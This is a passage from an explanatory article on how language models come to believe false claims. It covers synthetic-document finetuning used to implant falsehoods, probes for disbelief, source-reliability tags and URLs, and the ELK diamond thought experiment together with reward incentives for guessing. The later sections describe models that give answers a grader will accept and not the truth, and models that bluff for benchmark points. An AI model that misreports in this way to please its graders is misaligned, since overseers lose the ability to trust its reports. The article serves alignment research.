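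A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and included 20 subjects they had not trained the model on. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every subject. They implanted the true claims so that the probe could not succeed merely by detecting recent training on synthetic text. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

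Where the probe did succeed, it may have detected something other than disbelief. Part of it responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as hitting a baseball that travels at 90% of the speed of light. Another part responded to whether something is normal or unusual, and the synthetic documents contained far more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do. A document that calls its claim "unexpected" could leave a trace that a probe can detect even if the model firmly believes the claim. Because of this wording, finetuned models also often named the implanted belief when the researchers asked whether they had any surprising beliefs.

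Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief more directly in the small model Qwen3-8B. They used a Jacobian lens, which converts the activations in a middle layer into the words they make the model more likely to produce later. They counted how many of the lens's top ten words immediately after a claim meant something like "false" or "mistaken". For the original model, the average was 0.534 after false claims and 0.007 after true ones. Models finetuned on a single false claim averaged 0.006 after that claim, about the same as the original model after true claims, but 0.324 after false claims on which other models had trained. Using a lens fitted to each model's own activations did not change the results, so the low figure probably isn't caused by the lens failing after finetuning.

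### Documents that say they are false

A person who reads "everything below is false" before an article about oven temperatures will probably not change how they bake. Slocum and colleagues tested whether such a warning keeps a model from believing false documents. In one version, they began every synthetic document with a sentence saying that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models "believe something false". In another, they added a summary of the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong.

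Both warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even though the model could understand the warnings. When the researchers showed it one of these documents and asked whether the document was trustworthy, the model easily found the warning and recognised that the document was false.

More conspicuous wording in the warnings didn't help. One version called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", but the model still came to believe the plausible claims. Turning the documents into conversations, with the warning in the user's question or the assistant's reply, didn't help either. The original Llama model also rated many of the documents without warnings as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its answers.

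Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining synthetic document finetuning, then implanted the claims using that technique. The model adopted them as readily as before. In all these cases, the model could recognise a false or artificial document when asked, but this did little to change what it learned from such documents.

### Why might a warning fail?

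The way the penalty works may explain this, though these experiments don't test that directly. Suppose a document begins with the warning and later contains the words "Professional bakers preheat the oven to 450". Before finetuning, the model might give "450" a probability of 0.05 at that point, for a penalty of 3.00. Raising the probability to 0.90 reduces the penalty to 0.11. Training makes this change because "450" is the next token, regardless of the earlier warning.

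The model could lower the penalty by learning either that bakers use 450°F or that documents with this warning give the temperature as 450°F. Both lessons produce the same predictions on the training documents, because every synthetic document about cakes has the warning. The web pages in the mixture rarely mention oven temperatures, so they don't favour either lesson. The two differ only when a user later asks about baking without the warning in the conversation. A model that learned the first lesson will then answer 450°F, and one that learned the second will answer 350°F.

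The first lesson may be easier to learn. Words such as "oven" and "bakers" appear near the claim and already affect the model's prediction of a temperature, so strengthening those links is a small change. Limiting the change to documents with a warning takes an extra step that doesn't reduce the penalty. The model is also penalized for predicting the warning's words badly, but learning to predict them only makes it more likely to write such a warning at the start of a similar document.

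The short tag in the standard method offers some support for this explanation. It reduced how often models brought up the claim in unrelated conversations, but it did not strongly affect how deeply they believed it. So a model can learn from the way a document begins that a certain subject is coming up, and still apply the claim everywhere.

The explanation also has to account for the egregious claims, since warnings did weaken the model's belief in those. Perhaps a warning that a document is false raises the probability the model gives to absurd claims that follow, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. Training would then have less prediction error to reduce by changing the model's beliefs about gravity. For a plausible claim, the warning changes the prediction less, since the model might have given the claim a high probability anyway.

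Researchers could test this explanation by adding documents without warnings that give the correct temperature, so that a model could no longer predict both kinds of document well by ignoring the warning. If the explanation is right, the model should then associate the false claim with the warning and repeat it less often elsewhere.

Sutradhar and Roger found that a claim can stay tied to a cue. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, and before each document they put a tag containing a statement of its claim. To preserve the model's normal behaviour, they also trained it on ordinary questions without a claim in the tag, using the original model's answers. When they used small adjustments to the weights, the model adopted a false claim only when the claim was in the tag. With adjustments two or four times larger, it also adopted claims with no tag present. So whether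 a model adopts a false claim without the tag can depend on details of training as well as on what the documents say.

### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found one framing that prevented belief. They finetuned the model on synthetic conversations whose system prompt gave the false account, labeled it false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true. The assistant's replies in these conversations treated the account as true. When they removed the system prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer asserted even the plausible claims.

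Both the instruction and the format seem to matter. A similar instruction to pretend, placed at the top of documents, prevented belief in the egregious claims but only weakened belief in the others on the hardest test. Conversations with only a warning didn't prevent belief in the plausible claims either.

Slocum and colleagues think the training changed a part of the model that handles role-play but not its ordinary way of answering. A simpler possibility is that the model could take its answers from the false account in the system prompt, so training did less to store them in its weights. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the false account, and the model still believed the plausible claims.

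The result fits the philosophical distinction between fiction and falsehood. For Walton, a text is fiction because it directs readers to imagine something, which the instruction to pretend does and a warning that a document is false doesn't. In this test, make-believe affected the model's other answers less than labelled falsehoods did. That is encouraging for stories written at a user's request, since the user has asked the model to imagine, but a novel in a pretraining corpus rarely comes with such an instruction. Even if it did, the weaker results for documents suggest that the model might still come to believe some of the novel's claims.

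### Does it matter who makes the claim?

If a model trusted reputable sources more, it should adopt a claim more readily when a famous university supports it. Slocum and colleagues took their finished documents and had Claude revise them in four ways, changing as little else as possible:

- It replaced the made-up people and institutions with well-known, credible ones.
- It replaced them with believable but fictional ones.
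- It removed all affiliations and signs of credibility.
- It replaced technical language with everyday language.

The first three revisions did not change how strongly the model adopted the claims. Using everyday language weakened belief on some tests, especially when the model had to choose between full accounts of the true and false versions. Those accounts use technical language, so a model trained on simpler text may have been at a disadvantage on that test. The simpler documents were also more generic, so it is hard to know which change caused the drop.

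Other revisions had larger effects. The researchers started with poor documents, some of which still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Stating the claim more directly and making the details consistent across documents helped. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

This doesn't show that models ignore sources in general. Every synthetic document about a claim supported it, so the model never had to choose between a reputable source that affirmed the claim and a doubtful one that denied it. Testing whether a model can learn which sources to trust requires sources that disagree, or that differ in how often they are right.

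### Do invented facts blur the line between real and fictional?

A model might adopt one false claim and otherwise judge the world as before, or it might become more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger measured this in Qwen3-8B with their separation score, the gap between the average probability of "real" for real entities and for fictional ones. For each entity *e*, they calculated this probability as

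p(e) = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)].

For example, if the model gives "real" a probability of 0.6 and "fictional" a probability of 0.2, then p(e) is 0.75. The value of p(e) is averaged over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. Each fictional entity is matched with a real one of the same type.

They did this twice, with different fictional entities. The first set came from famous stories. For example, they matched the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* to Toyota. The researchers made up the second set, which included a mineral called orrenite, matched to olivine, and a river called the Ondari, matched to the Irrawaddy. The table compares the original model with the average of 25 models, each finetuned on documents about a single false claim.

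| Fictional entities used | Model | p(e), real entities | p(e), fictional entities | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Known fiction | Finetuned | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | Finetuned | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The finetuned models could still tell famous fiction from reality, but they did much worse with names they had never encountered. This was almost entirely because they judged invented things to be real. Their confidence in the real entities barely changed, and rose slightly in the second set.

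The original model may have relied partly on a rule of thumb that a mineral it has never encountered probably doesn't exist. That rule works well on this test because the real entities are mostly familiar. Finetuning on thousands of documents that present something untrue as fact could weaken the rule, even for minerals and rivers that the documents never mention. This would be worrying in cases like the imagined novel about Ed Sheeran's Olympic medal, because a model that has learned to recognise only famous inventions would have no way to tell that a new one is made up.

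The experiment doesn't show that the change happened because the documents were false, since Sutradhar and Roger didn't finetune comparison models on documents about obscure things that really exist. Such models might also become more willing to call an unfamiliar name real, and they would often be right. The damage also depends on the training mixture. The model that learned many false claims, each with its own tag, scored 0.842 on the invented entities. Besides the tags, its mixture included documents about true claims and ordinary questions, and any of these may have helped.

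### Learning about events that never happened

Slocum and colleagues mostly replaced something the model had already learned. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a dataset about made-up people and events, so that existing knowledge should neither help nor interfere. GPT-4o invented a short premise for each event, expanded it into a sheet of names, places and other details, and used the sheet to write news articles, social media posts, encyclopaedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. The researchers avoided science fiction and fantasy because they wanted text that could pass for ordinary web pages.

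They also generated questions about the documents and discarded those that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the documents. Then they continued training several open models from the Llama and Gemma families on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% real web text. They did not train the models on the questions.

Accuracy on four-choice questions about the events rose, and it rose more in larger models. Training on the web text alone brought no such improvement. The models learned least from the sheets of details, even though they memorised them almost perfectly, which shows that being able to recite a text does not guarantee being able to use its contents. They learned more when the same details were spread over several kinds of document, which agrees with what Slocum and colleagues found about variety.

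Kirchenbauer and colleagues left all documents about a third of the events out of the training text. The models still improved on questions about those events, though slightly less than on the events they had read about, so some of the improvement didn't come from learning about particular events. The models may have learned what kinds of names and details GPT-4o tends to invent, which would make some answers easier to guess. This is a general problem with machine-written test material, because models can raise their scores by learning the writing model's habits as well as the facts.

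The questions also don't test whether the models treated the events as real. A reader of the Sherlock Holmes stories can say where Holmes lived without believing he existed, and a model could likewise name the winner of an invented election while treating the election as fiction. To find out, the researchers would have to ask whether the election happened, or give the model a task whose answer depends on that, such as listing the town's real mayors.

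The documents are also not fiction in the philosophers' sense, because a made-up news report that looks genuine does not invite anyone to imagine its contents. In that sense, it is closer to Janet Cooke's "Jimmy's World" than to a novel. *FictionalQA* therefore shows that models can learn facts from documents about unreal events, but not how they would treat the same events in a story that is recognisably fiction.

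### People learn errors from stories too

People can pick up errors from a text even when they know it is fiction. The psychologists Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger reported in 2003 that people who had read short stories containing factual errors later gave some of those errors as answers on a general knowledge test. These readers had taken a detail from the background of a story and applied it to the world, as did the readers who learned from Conan Doyle that snakes climb bell-ropes.

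This makes the models' behaviour less strange, but the comparison is loose. An adult who picks up a wrong date from a novel usually doesn't conclude that its hero existed, whereas the finetuned versions of Qwen3-8B became more willing to accept invented things as real. The people in the study also read only a few stories, while Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents to implant a single claim, so we can't tell from these results whether people or models are easier to mislead.

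## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

A reader who takes a date from a novel is relying on the novelist's word. People rely on someone's word for most of what they know about history, medicine and distant places. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony, and it is almost all a language model gets in pretraining. The model would pick up fewer errors if it learned more from reliable writers than from unreliable ones, but philosophers have long disagreed about what makes it reasonable to trust a writer.

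### Hume and Reid

In his 1748 essay on miracles, David Hume argued that we have reason to believe witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. On this view, a passenger has reason to trust a train timetable if it has usually been right before.

Thomas Reid disagreed, writing in 1764 that people are born with a tendency to believe others and a matching tendency to tell the truth. He argued that if trust came from experience, small children would be the most suspicious people, but they are the most trusting and learn from experience when to doubt. On Reid's view, we may accept testimony unless we have a reason not to.

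The usual objection to Hume is that nobody has checked more than a tiny share of what they believe. Someone who says atlases have proved reliable has mostly compared them with road signs, maps and other people's reports, which are also testimony. Hume's defenders reply that we can judge whether a particular speaker is sincere and competent without first proving that people in general are. The objection to Reid is that his rule seems to permit gullibility. How serious this is depends on how well the listener notices reasons for doubt.

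Hume's view would require a model to check its sources against facts it has learned in some other way. In pretraining, it can mostly just compare texts with other texts, so a source's track record reflects how often it agrees with the rest of the corpus. A hundred websites that copied the same myth from one another would therefore appear reliable about it.

Reid's view requires less of a listener, and standard pretraining resembles it in one respect, since it applies the same penalty to every document. But his rule covers people who are telling us something as fact, which novelists aren't doing. It also requires a listener who responds to reasons for doubt, and finetuned models often came to believe a claim despite an explicit warning.

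### Tags with a track record

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model can learn to rely on a source based only on its track record. The researchers gave each of 4,000 famous people a meaningless alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training documents were questions and answers that used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Others were one-line definitions that linked an alias to a name.

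Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates when, according to the answers, abc had lived in the United Kingdom.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on this mixture, then on a second stage that contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people. The second stage had no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. When they then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more questions correctly if the definition had carried the reliable tag. They measured the differences over 20 runs with different tags and aliases, and describe them as "small but significant". The gap was wider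 when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

During training, the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. So it had apparently memorised the definitions with the unreliable tag, but used them less.

The effect depended on how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, it made no difference which one a definition carried. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95% of the time, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on right definitions with the unreliable tag. It did this even though the training answers about those people showed which definitions were right. A source's reputation can therefore outweigh direct evidence that the source is wrong in a particular case.

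Some definitions in the second stage carried a third tag that the model had never encountered. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and when they combined the two stages, the model did better with the reliable tag. In the two-stage version, the model seems to have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than it learned to rely on the reliable one, which is closer to Reid's view than to Hume's.

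### How can a tag change what a model learns?

One explanation involves the gradient, the list of small changes to the weights that training would make in response to a document. Krasheninnikov and colleagues calculated one gradient for a new definition and another for a correct answer about the same alias, and compared them using

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (|g| |h|),

which is 1 if the two lists g and h point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After the first stage, the similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, even though the model had not yet trained on any of them. A training step on such a definition therefore also moves the model further towards the right answers.

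The reason the gradients line up is less clear. Training in small batches is known to favour weights at which different examples have similar gradients. The effect shrank as the batches grew and almost vanished when each step used nearly all the data, but the model also did worse overall, so this test doesn't establish whether small batches are the cause.

Another explanation is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to retrieve only one kind. The researchers trained a probe on the activations for a question to detect which tag the alias's definition had carried. The probe did no better than chance with the standard word order, so the model probably doesn't infer the tag when it answers. It might still retrieve definitions only from where it stores those with the reliable tag.

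*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect as an inference in which the source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains why other documents agree with it. It also cites a similar 2023 result by Lukas Berglund and colleagues. The failed probe gives no sign that the model represents such a hypothesis when it answers, though a person might reason this way.

In this experiment, "reliable" means only that a tag agreed with the other training documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trust conspiracy theories in the same way if enough text seemed to support them. They used only artificial data, so their results don't show whether the effect occurs in ordinary pretraining.

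### Web addresses in pretraining

The closest thing to a tag in real training data is a web address. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) proposed putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of every document. Their evidence came from artificial biographies. One eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times during training. The rest was junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million people who rarely appeared more than once.

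Junk data cut how much the model learned from the useful biographies, measured in bits of knowledge per weight, by a factor of up to 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li began each useful biography with a special token, the reduction was only about twofold. It disappeared when the model also encountered each useful biography 300 times instead of 100.

So a model can learn by itself which label marks text worth memorising. But all the biographies were fictional, and the useful ones differed from the junk only in how often they appeared. If a domain's pages often repeated the same myths, a model might learn to treat the domain's name as a sign that those myths are worth memorising too.

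Gao and colleagues tried the proposal on real web pages. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put the domain name before each page, without training the model to predict it. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for standard training. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average.

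Most of these benchmarks test school science, general knowledge and common sense, but one is TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. Standard training on 240 billion tokens reached 37.8%, as did training on pages that a classifier had selected for quality. The addresses helped about as much as more or better data did. Each method had only one training run, so the differences among these three scores mean little.

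Addresses could also steer the finished model. Without an address in the prompt, it answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly. Starting the prompt with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster raised this to 60.9%, while using the address of the anonymous forum 4chan lowered it to 53.6%. Made-up addresses such as factquizmaster.com could help too. Developers can use this, but anyone can register a trustworthy-sounding domain. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing addresses with scrambled codes, and concluded that the label's main role is to group documents from the same source. The codes resemble Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random tags, which also meant nothing until the model learned in training how reliable the text with each tag was.

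Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a model of similar size on a different collection of web pages, labelling the pages with either their full address, a score from 0 to 5 for educational value, or their topic and format. Only the address sped up learning, and the gain appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. On those tests, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion. Without examples, the average scores were almost the same (46.9% and 46.7%). Adding the educational score to the address cancelled the benefit. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, perhaps because their data, models and testing software were different.

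Detailed quality scores may work better than coarse ones. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), fine-grained scores sped up pretraining about as much as URLs did, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference.

Developers have since used labels of this kind to train large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) began each training document with its content type, language, domain and source, because such labels make the text that follows easier to predict. That is a reason to expect the model to learn faster, but not to expect it to learn more from truthful sources. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tested which claim the model believed when two sources conflicted.

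### Jokes, fan fiction and the Britannica

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so they also have to judge sources as they read. Google's AI Overviews places a machine-written summary above search results. In 2024, soon after its release, it told people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) reports that this advice apparently came from joking Reddit posts and articles in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. In July 2025, Google was still not showing summaries for those searches. These mistakes show that satire can reach users as fact even when the satirist is well known, though a few famous cases are not enough to calculate an error rate.

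Ahdritz and Kleiman tested this in a controlled setting. They made up government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, 4chan and the fan fiction site fanfiction.net. Each document had a matching web address. They prompted four models to ignore untrustworthy sources, and the table shows how often fan fiction still misled them.

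| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" when only the fan fiction gives an answer | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Choose the Britannica's figure over the fan fiction's | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Keep the fan fiction's claims out of a summary | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

When the sources disagreed, the models usually chose the encyclopaedia, and the three that reason before answering did so more than 90% of the time. When a story was the only source, the models nearly always repeated its invented figure, even though every model could identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini wrote that fan fiction is "creative writing, not a factual source", then included the story's invented grant programme in its summary.

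Newer models have replaced all four, so the rates are out of date. The first task is also somewhat artificial, because a story can contain real facts, and a helpful answer might give the figure and say that it comes from fan fiction. But the instructions were clear, and the models could apparently recognise the documents as fiction. They needed to use that judgement when deciding what to assert.

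### Reputation and popularity

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability with real news sites. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the share of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that a site had given a figure, and asked again. The figure was the correct answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in their reliability ratings, which combined several rating systems.

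The measure of source discernment is the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how much it changes the model's answer. It is 1 if more reliable sites always change the answer more and 0 if there is no relation. Thirteen models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. Larger and newer models did no better, and GPT-5, the newest, scored 0.03. A site's popularity had more influence than its reliability (0.07 against 0.03 overall), although both effects were small.

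Some questions have answers in single digits and others in the millions, and this difference in scale could hide an effect. But when Ashkinaze and colleagues compared two sites on the same question with the same size of error, the more reliable site caused the larger change only 51% to 52% of the time.

Despite these results, the models may still know something about news sites. When asked to rate the sites first, they gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with the official ones. Rating the sites also raised source discernment, but only to 0.09. Discernment was 0.46 when measured against the models' own ratings. So the models judged the sites imperfectly and then made only partial use of those judgements.

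Ignoring the source is also less of a fault in this test because reliable and unreliable sites were equally likely to give the right figure, and four out of five figures were wrong. If a model could already answer correctly, it made sense to keep that answer whichever site contradicted it, and GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers. A source's reputation matters most when the model has no basis for an answer of its own.

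Models respond more clearly to a source's credibility when two sources in the prompt contradict each other. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models clearly prefer sources that people consider more credible, in artificial conflicts designed to isolate the effect of the source. Ahdritz and Kleiman's models also did much better when they had two sources to compare. Choosing between an encyclopaedia and a story may be easier than deciding how much to change an existing answer because of one newspaper.

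### When the prompt states the reliability

A researcher can avoid the question of reputation by telling the model how often a source is right. Suppose a source picks one of four answers. It is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. If it picks D, a rational reader should multiply the odds of D against any other answer by

3r / (1 − r).

For a source that is right 90% of the time, this is 27. At 25%, which is chance, it is 1, so the reader should learn nothing. At 0%, it is 0, and the reader can rule out D.

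In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt said the source was 25% or 0% reliable. Both moved further towards it at 1% than at 5%. The models seem to favour an answer partly because it was suggested.

Other models and prompts give different results. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model followed wrong hints 1.3% of the time when their source was described as 20% accurate, and 58.6% of the time when it was described as 90% accurate. A Claude model's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while Qwen3-32B's hardly changed. It can be reasonable to follow a source that is usually right, even when it turns out to be wrong, so the higher rates don't necessarily reflect bad judgment.

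### The river and the spirits

People more often have to judge a source from its past performance, as Hume thought they should. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a log from a fictional village where two men forecast the river's level for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various claims were when one man or the other endorsed them.

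All six models used the record, rating a new river forecast 15 to 41 points higher when the better forecaster made it. Five also rated his claims about hidden natural causes 18 to 30 points higher, such as the claim that conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. But when he blamed the fever on spirits of the burial ground, his record added at most 6 points.

Low starting points could explain some of this. If an endorsement triples the odds of a claim, it raises a 50% probability to 75%, but a 4% probability only to 11%. The models rated unendorsed claims about spirits 7 or lower. Guan therefore also asked them to answer as residents of a village where people take spirits for granted, which raised the starting points to between 26 and 63. The gap remained in four of the five models.

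Hume argued that even a good witness's report of a miracle has to be weighed against everything we know about nature. Similarly, psychologists have found that children prefer informants who have been right before but don't assume that expertise in one subject carries over to every other.

Another of Guan's experiments suggests that the models may be matching the style of a statement to its speaker. In an earlier study, volunteers from 24 countries gave obscure New Age statements more credence when they came from a scientist than when they came from a spiritual guru (4.34 against 3.69 on a seven-point scale). The language models mostly preferred the guru. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, most of the models switched to the scientist, although the new statements were just as meaningless. The experiment used only two statements in each version, so it is a weak basis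 for a general conclusion.

### Why labels can work when credentials don't

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model can learn to discount a source, but Slocum and colleagues found that a model's beliefs hardly depended on how credible the people and institutions in their documents seemed. The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in several ways.

Across hundreds of definitions, the random tags always indicated whether a definition was reliable, and using them made the training answers easier to predict. A famous university's name is a less reliable sign, because it appears in research papers but also in advertisements, hoaxes and articles that debunk the hoaxes. A writer can add it to any document, so a model that had learned from the whole web might reasonably give it little weight.

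The studies also used different amounts of text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed their model a one-line definition of each new alias ten times. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, all in agreement. If a model learns slightly less from each document by an unknown author, that difference may disappear long before the last document.

The tests with encyclopaedias and news sites measure a different ability, because the model reads the source and answers without any change to its weights. A model could do well on these tests and still absorb whatever it trains on, whether or not the source is reliable.

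A direct test would pretrain two models on the same pages, but include the pages' web addresses for only one of them. Some pages would come from two made-up sites, one accurate about well-known matters and the other often wrong. The sites would also state contradictory invented facts about new subjects, and the researchers would vary how many pages each site had. If the model trained with addresses favored the accurate site's claims even when the other site had ten times as many pages, it would have learned to give a track record more weight than repetition. The researchers would also need subjects on which the accurate site was right and most other pages were wrong, to show that the model was responding to accuracy and not just to agreement with the rest of the corpus.

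## Do rewards for correct answers teach truth or the grader's opinion?

Even if a model learned which sources to trust, post-training could reward it for something other than truth. The grader that scores its answers normally has only the question and the answer, not the model's activations, and it often can't observe what the answer is about.

Suppose a user asks when a package will arrive, and a model with no access to shipping records replies that it should take three to five business days. A rater comparing this reply with "I don't know" can see that it is polite and complete, but not that the model had nothing to base it on. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) uses this example to argue that human raters tend to prefer confident answers, so their ratings teach models to sound as if they know. DeVilling also cites a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, in which evaluators rated a chatbot's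 replies to patients higher than doctors' replies for quality and empathy. The study did not separately check whether the replies were accurate.

A grader who already has the right answer can reward the truth rather than an opinion. But developers also want good answers to questions nobody has checked, and a high score on checked questions doesn't establish how a model will answer those.

### Reporting the facts or predicting the grader

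*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, explains the difficulty with a story about a diamond. An AI system guards the diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for the owners to understand. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in a camera's video and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The owners approve plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video would look just as good if a thief had put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera.

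The predictor must somehow represent the photograph to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft. The owners want this information, so they train another part of the system, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can score its answers only when they know the truth, so they train it on simple break-ins that anyone could follow on video.

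The owners hope training will produce what Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, a reporter that puts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at each point in space, and the translator would find the diamond among those points and report its location. But training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

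| What happens | What the video shows | Owners' answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose the owners train the reporter on 1,000 cases without any hidden tampering, and give it a point whenever its answer matches theirs. A direct translator and a human simulator would each earn 1,000 points, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the translator. Now suppose the training data also includes ten thefts with photographs, which the owners fail to notice. The human simulator earns 1,010 points and the direct translator still earns 1,000, although only the translator was right every time.

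Better graders would help, but they wouldn't remove the ambiguity. The owners could correct those ten labels if they hired inspectors who found the photographs. But a reporter that predicted the inspectors' conclusions would then get full marks too, and it would still report that the diamond was safe whenever a thief fooled the inspectors.

The same thing can happen with ordinary questions. If the grader believes, as many people do, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that represents the claim as false gets more reward for affirming it. Asking the model whether it is honest doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe, so it says yes when asked whether it is now completely honest.

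Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already models what is going on, and they don't claim that training will produce the human simulator instead. But they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They argue that richer training data and adjustments that might favour the translator could also fail. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but most of the proposals explored approaches its researchers had already considered.

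### Why guessing pays

A grader who knows every answer can still teach a model to make things up. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A model that has never read Adam Kalai's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, compared with zero for admitting ignorance.

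Kalai and colleagues point out that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score, however unlikely the guess is to be right. They compare language models to students who bluff in exams, and argue that this is why hallucinations survive post-training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

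Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, with one point for each correct answer. It has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 20% chance on the other 40. If it answers everything, its expected score is 57 + 8 = 65 points. If it answers "I don't know" to the 40 hard questions, its expected score drops to 57, although it gives 32 fewer wrong answers on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question. The model would be instructed to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

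To derive this penalty, let *p* be the model's chance of being right and *k* the cost of a wrong answer. On average, answering earns

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*.

This is more than the 0 points for "I don't know" only if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *k*. Because *p*/(1 − *p*) grows as *p* grows, setting *k* to *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile exactly when *p* is above *t*.

With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with a threshold of 90% it costs 9. For 75%, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3 (2 is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds). With a penalty of 3, a model that answers all 100 questions can expect 65 − 3 × 35 = −40 points. If it answers only the 60 it is confident about, it can expect 57 − 3 × 3 = 48.

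India's JEE exam deducts points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state how confident a model should be before answering, because the best strategy depends on the penalty. A model that guesses often does better when the penalty is small, and one that guesses rarely does better when it is large. They also want the best-known benchmarks to adopt this rule, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if developers were still competing on tests that reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing.

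But a model scores best by answering when it is confident enough that the grader will accept its answer, even if the answer is false. If the grader believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a model that predicts this will affirm the claim at any confidence threshold. The penalty discourages bluffing, but it doesn't favor the direct translator over the human simulator.

### Rewarding stated confidence

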